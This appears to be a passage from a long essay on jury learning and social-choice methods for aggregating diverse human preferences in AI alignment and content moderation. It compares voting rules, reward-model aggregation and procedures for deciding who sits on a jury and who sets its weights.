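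Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse, but the counts overstate the evidence for this. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost unrelated to one another, with an average correlation of 0.08 or 0.09, about as low as in the mixed juries. Yet all four rules picked the same winner for them on every question. Both exceptions came from 21st-century juries, whose members agreed with one another much more. In those two cases, the rules picked different answers that took the same side, such as two different arguments against witch trials.

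### One jury, two answers

The mixed jury's vote on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men shows how much the rule can matter. Readers need only three of the ten answers to follow the vote. "Refusal" says that Heaven set man over woman. "Gradual vote" says that women who kept factories and hospitals running during the war have earned a vote, which Parliament should grant in orderly steps. "Full rights" calls for the same rights as men, without conditions. The table shows the most frequent winner and its share of the 200 draws.

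| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | refusal, 100% | refusal, 100% | refusal, 100% | refusal, 100% |
| 20th century | gradual vote, 67% | gradual vote, 81% | gradual vote, 97% | gradual vote, 94% |
| 21st century | full rights, 100% | full rights, 95% | full rights, 55% | full rights, 93% |
| Mixed | refusal, 55% | refusal, 67% | gradual vote, 66% | gradual vote, 66% |

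Multiplying the average weights of each camp by the ratings of each answer shows why the rules split.

| Camp | Expected seats | Refusal | Gradual vote | Full rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalists | 7.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| 16th-century reformists | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| 20th-century traditionalists | 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| 20th-century liberals | 5 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
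| 21st-century progressives | 7 | −3.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 21st-century conservatives | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.7 |

Every camp finds the gradual vote acceptable, but few jurors are certain to rank it first. The refusal has large blocks of both firm supporters and firm opponents.

A simplified jury of 30, with invented numbers, reproduces the split. Suppose 12 jurors rank refusal first, the gradual vote second and full rights last. Ten rank them in the opposite order. The other eight rank the gradual vote first, with five putting refusal second and three putting full rights second.

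Refusal wins under plurality with 12 first places. It also wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the gradual vote, with eight first places, and leaves refusal to beat full rights 17 to 13. But the gradual vote wins under Copeland's method because it beats both other answers head to head, refusal by 18 to 12 and full rights by 20 to 10. It also wins the Borda count, with 38 points to 29 for refusal and 23 for full rights.

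So the answer depends on the rule as well as the jurors' views, and none of the four rules is obviously the right one. It also depends on which jurors are drawn. In Freedman's simulation, the mixed jury's usual winner lost in at least a third of the draws under every rule. A developer who drew only one mixed jury of 30 would leave much of the decision to chance.

### Near-copies among the answers

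Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. This matters for language models, which often express one idea in many wordings.

Suppose the simplified example also includes a paraphrase of the refusal, which every juror ranks just below the original. The Borda count now gives refusal 59 points and the gradual vote 56, so adding a redundant answer puts refusal ahead of the gradual vote. Under plurality, the paraphrase can make refusal lose. If the 12 supporters of refusal instead split evenly between the two wordings, each wording gets six votes and full rights wins with ten. Instant runoff eliminates one wording, transfers its votes to the other, and elects refusal as before.

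The ten answers in the experiment deliberately included near-copies, among them three versions of the religious refusal. If near-copies can change the result under a voting rule, the choice of candidates can decide the vote. This weakens Freedman's argument that voting limits an AI system's power because the system can only propose candidates.

Developers who never hold a vote have the same problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training one reward model on pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the model ranks responses exactly by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority label, the model follows Copeland's rule instead.

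### What a simulation leaves out

The simulated voters' six moral weights can't represent factual beliefs, and the witchcraft question exposes this weakness. Under all four voting rules, the 20th-century jury elected an answer that calls punishing witches the magistrate's duty. Few real people of that century would have agreed, because most didn't believe that witches had harmed anyone. Shared functions learned from real comparisons might do better, but only if the training questions revealed such beliefs.

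Freedman says the winning answers chosen by uniform groups largely follow from how the groups were constructed. The experiment shows how the method works and that the voting rule can matter. It gives no evidence of how real people would vote, or of how often the voting rules would choose different answers to ordinary requests.

Checking whether modeled jurors choose the answer that real ones would have chosen requires many people's rankings of the same answers. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that PRISM's participants didn't respond to the same prompts, which is why they added simulated judgments. In DICES-350, raters judged the same conversations, but each conversation has only one reply to judge.

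### How far an aging jury drifts

Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury to keep up with changing values. The developer recruits $N$ people in each period, seats everyone from the latest $\omega$ periods and retires the rest. Only the direction of a juror's weights matters for the ranking. The error is the distance between the jury's distribution of directions and the population's, or how far one would have to move the jury's views, on average, to reproduce the population's. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per period, then

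$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{estimation}+\text{sampling}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The estimation term is the average distance between the jurors' fitted and true directions. Asking each juror for more comparisons should reduce it, but recruiting more jurors doesn't. The sampling term arises because a limited number of people can't represent a population exactly. The last term accounts for staleness. Jurors recruited $k$ periods ago are out of date by at most $k\delta$, and the average of these bounds, $0,\delta,\dots,(\omega-1)\delta$, is $(\omega-1)\delta/2$.

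A longer window provides more jurors but makes them staler. With six scoring functions, the sampling term shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the number of jurors, so halving it takes about 32 times as many jurors. If the term equals $n^{-1/5}$, with 100 recruits per period and $\delta=0.02$, the sampling and staleness terms add up to 0.40 for a window of one period, 0.33 for five and 0.34 for ten.

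The bound measures distance between values, and even a small distance can reverse a close vote. It also defines a person's true direction as the best fit that the frozen functions allow. If a new moral concern emerges that none of those functions measures, the jury can miss it completely while the bound stays small. The developer would eventually have to learn new functions, which is the resource-intensive step the method tries to avoid.

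### Filtering answers or training on the verdict

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment uses the jury as a filter at run time. The language model doesn't change, so the developer can replace a juror or switch the voting rule, and the next answer will reflect the change.

The jury takes little computation to run. Six functions and ten candidates require 60 scores, and each juror then needs only a few multiplications per candidate. Most of the extra computation comes from writing ten answers instead of one. The filter can only return an answer that the model wrote, so having more candidates helps. When Barreto and colleagues let a personalized model choose among up to 40 candidates, its advantage over an unpersonalized one grew with the number of candidates.

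The other option is to use the verdict as a training signal, rewarding the language model for answers that the jury prefers. In the ideal case described in the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, training changes the probability of each answer from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the jury's reward for one is higher by 0.1. With $\beta=1$, that answer's share of the two rises to 52%. With $\beta=20$, it rises to 88%. A narrow majority, or an accident caused by a near-copy, can thus become the model's usual answer.

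Training avoids generating extra candidates, but it fixes the jury's composition in the model's parameters. A developer who later wants different jurors has to train again. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, inferred how two simulated personas each weighted 29 reward functions and trained a separate summarization model for each persona. Each persona preferred its own model to the other's.

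An intermediate option, found in earlier methods cited by Bose and colleagues, is to train one language model per scoring function and blend the models at run time using any list of weights. The weights stay adjustable, but each blend uses only one list, so a jury would first have to be averaged into a single list.

Freedman expects a diverse jury to be harder to exploit than a single reward model, because an answer has to score well with many jurors at once. But the jurors all use the same scoring functions, so their errors are correlated and they provide less protection than the same number of independent jurors would.

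### Matching the public's split without rater identities

Many preference datasets record how many raters chose each response but not who they were. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, show what a developer can still do with them. They train a small set of reward models with mixing weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the models that prefer the first have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it:

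$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[R_j(x,y)>R_j(x,y')\big]=P(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

The bracket equals 1 if model $j$ prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, models with 60% of the weight should prefer the majority's answer and the rest should prefer the other. A single model that always prefers the majority's answer is off by 0.4 in this case, a squared error of 0.16.

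In principle, a fairly small set of models is enough. If the models copied $k$ randomly chosen people exactly, the expected squared error for a pair would be $P(1-P)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five models would therefore typically be off by ten percentage points or less. In practice, the researchers add one model at a time, training each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, one of which used scores from reward models instead of human choices, two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve. The gains tapered off at about six models.

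The models in the set don't correspond to actual people or groups, because infinitely many populations can produce the same soft labels. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair of answers, but nobody in the first ranks B first, while half the people in the second do.

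If a set of reward models is perfectly calibrated to how people split on each pair of answers, the Borda count and Copeland's method produce the same winner from the set as from the whole population, because they depend only on those splits. Plurality and instant runoff need full rankings, so they can produce the wrong winner from the set.

Halpern and colleagues mainly intend the set for training separate language models, one on each reward model, rather than for electing one answer. They would then show users several answers, let users pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the mixing weights. With random draws, a view held by 40% of people would prevail about 40% of the time instead of losing every vote. The developer can change the mixing weights without retraining, but can't use them to give, say, Black raters a third of the influence, because nothing in the data links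 any of the models to that group.

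## Who chooses the composition, and whether the weighting decision has only moved

Training on majority labels weights each group by how many of its members the dataset's builders happened to recruit, while jury learning lets the developer set the weights by assigning seats. Critics can fairly object that this only moves the weighting decision. A dataset whose raters are 74% White and a jury whose members are 25% White weight the groups differently, and the method provides no way to determine which weighting is right.

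Test data can't settle the question either. A developer can check how accurately the model predicts a juror's ratings, but every jury's verdict is correct by its own standard, so no error score favors one composition over another. Halpern and colleagues argue similarly that when raters sincerely disagree, training a reward model to fit one score to all of them involves choosing whose preferences to override, which the training objective can't justify. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations of annotator-level models describe differences between groups without saying which differences would be acceptable.

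The new arrangement may even be worse, because a developer who composes a jury can look at the verdicts first and could deliberately choose jurors who give the desired one. The mix of raters in an old dataset can be badly skewed, but nobody picked it to get a particular comment removed.

Gordon and colleagues concede much of this. They write that if a developer "selects racist jurors, then the resulting model will be racist", whether or not the developer intended it. They also warn that platforms could use a jury to "evade blame for content moderation decisions". They claim only that the procedure is sound, not that its outcomes are fair, and they doubt it will do much to change who holds power.

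### What the developer's choice gains from being explicit

The reply to the objection is that somebody always sets the weights, and that a jury lets people see, test, reverse and challenge the choice. Each of these claims is partly true.

The developer can see the jury's composition, but outsiders can see it only if the company publishes it. Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish it and also offer a public version of the interface where anyone can try other juries, but the software doesn't require them to do either. If a company followed this advice, an activist whose posts had disappeared could check whether people with opposing politics held most of the seats.

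Being able to test a jury's composition is a real gain. If someone argues that a group needs more seats, the developer can run the current and proposed juries on the same comments and show which verdicts would change. That comparison can't determine what the weights should be. It also depends on the model, because a model that understates the differences between groups, as Chen and Lee's did, makes the choice of jury look less important than it is.

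The developer can also change the jury's composition without retraining the model, but this may not repair the harm done under the old one. A comment restored after a month is too late for its discussion, and users who left because of abuse may not come back. A company can also use the same flexibility to undo a composition that its users fought for.

Gordon and colleagues compare objecting to a jury's composition with a Batson challenge, in which a party in a US court objects that the other side removed a juror for a forbidden reason, such as race. A judge rules on the objection, and both sides have to comply. A platform has no such judge unless it appoints one, so although jury learning makes the weighting decision easier to contest, it doesn't give anyone the right to do so.

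### Choices that a published composition leaves out

A list of jury seats doesn't show some of the most important decisions, starting with recruitment. A seat for a woman goes to a woman who does paid rating work and agreed to read abusive comments, and she may judge differently from women who avoid both. The survey's questions and any quality filters also limit who can have a seat.

The cutoff can matter as much as the allocation of seats. With the two groups from the earlier example, whose predicted ratings average 0.6 and 1.3, lowering the cutoff from 1 to 0.8 has about the same effect as moving three or four of the twelve seats. A company could publish a jury with equal shares and still remove many more comments by lowering the cutoff.

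The predictor affects how much each seat moves the score. If the model predicts half the real difference between the two groups, each seat moves the score half as far, and a community that negotiated four extra seats gets the effect of two. The aggregation rule matters too, since a rule that lets any one juror remove a comment gives a small group far more power than a majority vote does.

Gordon and colleagues add that someone must also decide which comments go to a jury, when to compose a new jury, and what happens when a human moderator disagrees with a jury's verdict. A useful published account would cover these decisions as well as the jury's composition.

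### Picking a jury for its verdict

Suppose a company wants to remove a post that criticizes it, and its rule is to remove posts that score above 1. The predicted ratings of three groups average 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. If each group has four seats on the jury, the post scores 0.97 and stays up. If the groups have three, four and five seats respectively, it scores 1.02 and comes down. The company could defend the first jury as equal treatment and the second as giving an extra seat to the people the post offends most. If it sees both scores before choosing a jury, it can pick the one that gives the result it wants and use the matching justification.

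A company could also exploit the random draw of jurors. If a close case comes out as "toxic" in 60% of runs, it has a 94% chance of getting that verdict at least once by running the program up to three times, and it could then report only that run.

People can choose jurors for their expected votes without meaning any harm. In the moderator study, three of the 16 moderators said they had adjusted a group's representation according to whether they expected it to agree with other groups about what is toxic. Six expected the jury to label more comments as toxic. A moderator may seat members of a group because they understand an insult or because they will object to it, and the two reasons are hard to tell apart.

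Fixing and publishing the rules beforehand would prevent both tricks. The company would have to commit to the seats, the cutoff, the aggregation rule, the version of the model and the random seed (the number that determines the program's random draws). An auditor with access to the system could then repeat the calculation and get the same verdict.

The company could still preview verdicts on last month's comments and commit to whichever jury removed the most criticism. Next month's comments will probably be similar, so publishing the rules stops a company from targeting individual posts but not from targeting a kind of post. Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Selection*, treat the choice of a selection procedure as a decision behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose the rules before they know what the parties will want. Applied strictly to a jury model, this would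 rule out previews, which well-meaning developers also use to learn what a composition does. One compromise would be to let people experiment with old comments and to apply any change only to new ones, after a notice period.

Cohen and colleagues have also devised a safeguard for cases where only one party knows how the candidates are likely to judge, which is the position of a company with previews. In *Adversarial Sampling* (2026), the informed party divides the $n$ candidates into $k$ groups of equal size $m$, in any way it likes, and a random draw then takes one person from each group. If $x_i$ is candidate $i$'s rating and $P_1,\dots,P_k$ are the groups, the expected average of the sample is

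$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in P_j}x_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,$$

which is the average of the whole pool, however the company forms the groups.

The company still controls how much the juries vary. Suppose the pool's ratings of a comment follow a bell curve with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the company forms twelve groups at random, about a third of juries score the comment at 1 or higher. If it sorts the raters from most lenient to strictest and cuts the list into twelve groups, fewer than 1% do. The safeguard therefore works well for a jury's average score, or for the median of many juries, but is weaker when a single jury's score has to pass a cutoff.

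### The developer, the population or the people affected

Gordon and colleagues hold that developers have a responsibility to decide explicitly whose voices their systems reflect. *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (Gordon, 2023) gives developers the same role. Developers can decide quickly, they know the product, and users know whom to blame. But developers have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the people whose comments they judge have no say.

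In an invented example from *Jury Learning*, the founder of a news-sharing site starts with a jury she thinks suits her community. She then invites members to try alternatives and agree on one. The example doesn't explain how the members reach agreement, which would be the hard part on a divided platform.

A developer could instead give each group seats in proportion to its share of the population. This rule is simple, treats everyone equally and leaves little room for tailoring the jury. But somebody still has to decide which population counts. Women are about half of a country's residents but may be a tenth of a gaming forum's members, so they would get six of twelve seats if the country is used and one if the forum is. Small groups also fare badly. A group with 8% of the population gets one juror, who can be outvoted every time, and a group with 3% gets none after rounding. In Chen and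 Lee's simulations, population shares also left some groups less well protected than others.

One argument for giving extra jury seats to the people a comment affects is that they may recognize an insult others miss, and they bear the harm if it stays up. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. A comment about how a church treats gay people affects gay people, members of the church, and the comment's author, who may lose an account over it. The developer also has to decide how many extra seats are enough, and the fact that a comment harms someone does not imply a particular number.

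### Stakeholders who set the weights

The people affected could also set the weights themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted a program to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how to balance need against driving distance.

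Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. A program learned from the answers how much weight that person gave to travel time, poverty and other factors. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, compared the resulting model with the learned one, and chose the one that represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

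The researchers also asked how much influence each group should have and averaged the answers. They then divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Average share of votes proposed | Votes per participant, out of 100 | Group's share if all had equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
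| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

All but one of the participants asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of 15 gave staff the most weight because staff know the whole operation. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed. A developer who chose these weights alone could not claim such broad support. Participants also said the process made them trust the program and the nonprofit more.

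The weights are still open to dispute. Each staff member counts for about as much as five employees of recipient organizations, even though the staff's own decisions produced the lopsided distribution. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after noticing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still thought the program was fair because many people had built it together. A donor's representative trusted it because he had come to know the researchers, which wouldn't happen on a platform with millions of users.

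Employees of the recipient organizations represented the people who eat the food, who had no vote themselves. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for these people, for privacy reasons, and that they usually don't know how the service works. The participants had volunteered in response to an email from the nonprofit, and all but one of them were White. The researchers and the nonprofit had therefore decided who counted as a stakeholder before the stakeholders set the weights.

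The researchers then ran the program on 1,760 past donations, and it spread them much more evenly than the staff had. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one organization gets everything, the program scored 42 and the staff 68. The median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But *WeBuildAI* compares the program only with the staff's decisions and with random choice. It doesn't report what the same models would have chosen with equal votes, so these results don't show that the 46% was a good choice.

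The participants also didn't choose the voting rule. They generally liked the Borda count, but some had trouble thinking of an alternative. Several noticed that the twelve recommended organizations often didn't include any group's first choice, which can happen because the Borda count favors compromises.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) applies a similar idea to public budgets. Citizens weight the areas of impact before an algorithm divides the money, which makes it harder for them to favor a particular project by adjusting the weights.

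### Virtual democracy

*WeBuildAI* is an example of virtual democracy, in which a program learns how each voter decides and then votes on that person's behalf. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an early version that learns a model of each voter from choices between pairs of options, summarizes the voters' models in a single model, and uses it to decide new cases. In a test with simulated voters, the single model's accuracy at picking the winner rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists uses of virtual democracy in decisions about self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchange.

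Giving everyone one vote removes the need to allot seats, but somebody still has to decide who belongs to the electorate. *Generative Social Choice* uses the term "stakeholders", but in the Pittsburgh food-donation project that category left out the people who ate the food.

A lack of data can also limit the choice of voters. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the Moral Machine, a large collection of people's opinions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Models of individuals had low accuracy because there were only 13 comparisons per person, so the researchers used models of countries as voters. If each country has one vote, a resident of Iceland has far more influence than a resident of India.

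The same paper objects to averaging all the voters' models into one. It proposes querying each model separately and combining the results with voting rules that give groups proportional influence over a series of decisions. On a jury, such a rule would let a like-minded minority win sometimes, although a platform would then have to explain why it treated similar comments differently.

Language models may make it easier to include more people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which builds on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, trained models to predict which of two policy proposals a citizen would prefer. The predictions captured more than party loyalty, and adding them to a probability sample gave better estimates of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. The method still starts from a sample, so someone must still decide whom to recruit.

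### Lotteries and strikes

Organizers of citizens' assemblies choose members partly by lot. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The organizers invite a random sample of the population, but those who accept are typically very unrepresentative, so the final panel is drawn with quotas for important groups. The lottery makes it hard to choose members for their opinions, but the organizers must still decide which groups matter, and no quota corrects for a characteristic they left out.

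A jury model already draws jurors at random, but from a pool of people who signed up for rating work. This reproduces only the last step of choosing an assembly by lot. Inviting random members of the public to become raters would be closer. Alternatively, an assembly chosen by lot could hear arguments and set the jury's composition, which the model would then apply to individual comments. This seems more promising than a lottery among existing raters, because the assembly's members could discuss the weights and would have no stake in particular verdicts.

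US courts draw potential jurors at random from a master list, and the judge dismisses those who are disqualified, for example because of bias. In almost every jurisdiction, each side can then strike a limited number of the rest without giving a reason. These challenges let each side remove some of the people it expects to be hostile, but neither side controls the jury.

The evidence on strikes is less encouraging. Minorities are often underrepresented before the strikes begin. Studies cited by Cohen and colleagues also found that prosecutors disproportionately struck younger people and defense lawyers older ones, so both groups lost seats. In an advocacy commentary, the Cato Institute (2026) accuses prosecutors of "jury-stacking" when they remove people who distrust the police. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2020) compares two common procedures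 in a theoretical model. Letting both sides see all the candidates before striking anyone excludes extreme jurors more effectively than presenting candidates one at a time, but it leaves minorities with worse representation.

Strikes could do more damage to a modeled jury than to a real one. The two sides could see each candidate's predicted vote, so they would rarely waste a strike, and they would remove the jurors who disagreed most with the rest, the people jury learning is meant to keep in.

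### The proportional methods of 2026

Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, asks how each side can guarantee itself a fair share of the seats. Suppose a court must choose ten jurors from 100 candidates, of whom one side likes 70 and the other side likes the remaining 30. A proportional jury would contain seven from the first group and three from the second. If each side can strike 45 candidates, the first side can remove all 30 that the second side likes. If each side picks five jurors instead, the second side gets five seats rather than its proportional three.

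Takatsuji's solution is to alternate between strikes and picks. Let $P$ be the number of candidates and $J$ the number of seats. At every stage, the number of strikes $b_i$ that one side has made must stay close to a multiple of the number of picks $a_j$ that the other side has made:

$$\frac{P-J}{J}\,a_j-\frac{P}{J}\;<\;b_i\;<\;\frac{P-J}{J}\,a_j+\frac{P}{J}.$$

With 100 candidates and ten seats, one side makes roughly nine strikes for each pick the other makes, with a margin of ten. Each side can then guarantee its proportional share by always picking its favorite remaining candidate and striking its least favorite.

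One weakness of the method is that a side can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose there are three candidates for one seat. The first side strikes one candidate, then the second side strikes another, and the remaining candidate gets the seat. The first side prefers A to B to C, and the second prefers B to A to C. If the first side honestly strikes C, the second strikes A and B gets the seat. If the first side strikes B instead, the second strikes C and the seat goes to A, the first side's first choice.

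The method also needs exactly two sides. Takatsuji proves that no procedure can guarantee proportional shares to six or more parties. With four candidates and two seats, there are six possible pairs of candidates, and each of six parties might like a different pair. Whichever two candidates get the seats, one party likes only the two who were left out. Takatsuji also shows that his mixture of strikes and picks can fail with only three parties. This is a serious limitation because disputes over online comments usually involve the author, the target, other readers, advertisers and the platform.

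Cohen and colleagues' *Adversarial Selection* also assumes two opposing sides, and adapts the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. One side divides the candidates into groups, and the other picks one person from each. Suppose there are 15 candidates, ranked from most lenient (1) to strictest (15), and three seats. The side that wants a strict jury forms one group of three and two groups of five, and leaves two people out. Because the other side will pick the most lenient person in each group, the strict side's best plan is to group 13 to 15, 8 to 12 and 3 to 7, which produces a jury of 3, 8 and 13. The jury is the same if the sides swap roles. Cohen and colleagues prove that, on three measures of distance, no other sample of three represents the 15 better.

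Both methods solve a problem with small juries, which may not resemble the candidates they were drawn from. A court can seat only a dozen people, and if a group makes up 10% of the candidates, 28% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries will have none of its members. A modeled jury hardly has this problem, because a program can count every rater in the pool, which represents the pool perfectly without any selection. The methods could still restrain a company that insisted on small juries, but they guarantee fair representation only of the existing candidates, and the company decides who those are.

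### Who chooses the people who choose

Each of these procedures depends on an earlier decision. If stakeholders set the weights, somebody has to identify the stakeholders. If an assembly sets them, its organizers have to choose its quotas. If opposing sides pick and strike jurors, somebody has to decide which sides take part.

One might hope to end this regress by finding weights that choose themselves. Suppose two groups each propose how to divide the votes between them. The first wants a share $a$ for itself, and the second would give it a share $b$. If we weight the proposals by the shares that result, the first group's share $w$ has to satisfy $w=aw+b(1-w)$, so

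$$w=\frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

If the first group asks for 70% and the second would give it 40%, the first ends up with 57%. If it asks for 90% instead, it gets 80%, and if it asks for everything, it gets everything, as long as the second group would give it some share. A group can therefore increase its share by asking for more, and someone must still decide that there are two groups before the calculation can be done.

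In practice, regresses like this end when people accept some decision as settled for the time being. The US Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, requires a jury pool that fairly represents the community, and a statute requires each federal district court to have a written plan for random selection. A law could similarly require large platforms to follow a published procedure. Smaller communities may reach actual agreement, as the food rescue participants nearly did. Members who dislike the result can also leave, though this is a much more realistic option on one of many small forums than on a platform that everyone uses.

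Voluntary participation is a weaker place to stop the regress if the developer keeps control. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which combines models from many contributors, suggests *WeBuildAI* as one way to govern such systems, but stresses that its own systems were "assembled and operated centrally, by us". If a company lets its users vote on the composition but can cancel the vote, the company still makes the final decision.

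None of these ways of ending the regress proves that the weights are right, but the regress is not a reason to return to majority labels. Elections also depend on an earlier rule about who can vote, and few people conclude that the choice of electorate doesn't matter. With majority labels, the regress ends with whoever recruited the raters, and they probably never thought of recruitment as a decision about whose views should count. The regress is therefore a good objection to presenting a jury as neutral, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights unexamined.

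### Where the jury metaphor fails

Gordon and colleagues borrow only two features of real juries, the group vote and the selection of members. They say that the model leaves out deliberation, so its twelve predicted ratings are separate first impressions, formed without hearing any objections. Salam (2026), in *Bias and Accuracy in Jury Selection*, points out that jurors can reach different decisions together than they would alone. One juror might explain that an innocent-looking phrase is a slur, and the others might change their minds. Discussion can also push a group toward extremes, so leaving it out isn't purely a loss.

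The food rescue study suggests that even private reflection can change a person's vote. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing down a scoring rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member emphasized travel time when comparing pairs of organizations but poverty and income when writing general rules. A model of either person would have depended on when and how the researchers asked, and raters who click through 20 comments don't get a similar chance to reconsider.

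The model predicts a juror's judgment from the comment's text and perhaps the messages before it, with no way to get more evidence. If the commenter was quoting an abuser in order to report him, or joking with a friend, a real jury could hear testimony about it.

Real jurors are also supposed to be impartial. Schwartzberg (2025) describes a puzzle in this ideal, which requires jurors to be disinterested and juries to be representative. If every juror judged strictly on the evidence, it would hardly matter whether the jury resembled the community. A developer who reserves seats for the people a comment targets is relying on those people's experience and giving up the requirement that jurors be disinterested. That may well be the better choice for judging harassment, but the developer then can't claim the impartiality that people associate with a court.

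Finally, a real juror can abstain, which *Power to the People?* (2022) describes as a possible form of participation in its own right, but a modeled juror can't. The model predicts a vote on every comment, including on subjects the rater would have declined to judge, and it keeps doing so after the rater has quit or changed their mind. In the food rescue study, an employee of a recipient organization rejected a model that matched his answers 90% of the time. He chose his own scoring rule, which matched only 76%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. Jury learning doesn't offer raters that choice, and the model he rejected scores higher on its usual measure of accuracy.

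These differences matter for responsibility. Real jurors hear a case and can be asked to defend their decision, but a modeled juror is a prediction about a rater who has decided nothing about the comment and usually doesn't know it exists. Gordon and colleagues say the organization that uses the classifier remains responsible for its decisions. In Pittsburgh, the program only recommended recipients and a staff member made the final choice, which almost all the participants welcomed. A platform that judges millions of comments can't have a person check each one, but it can name someone to hear appeals, with the power to overrule the jury.
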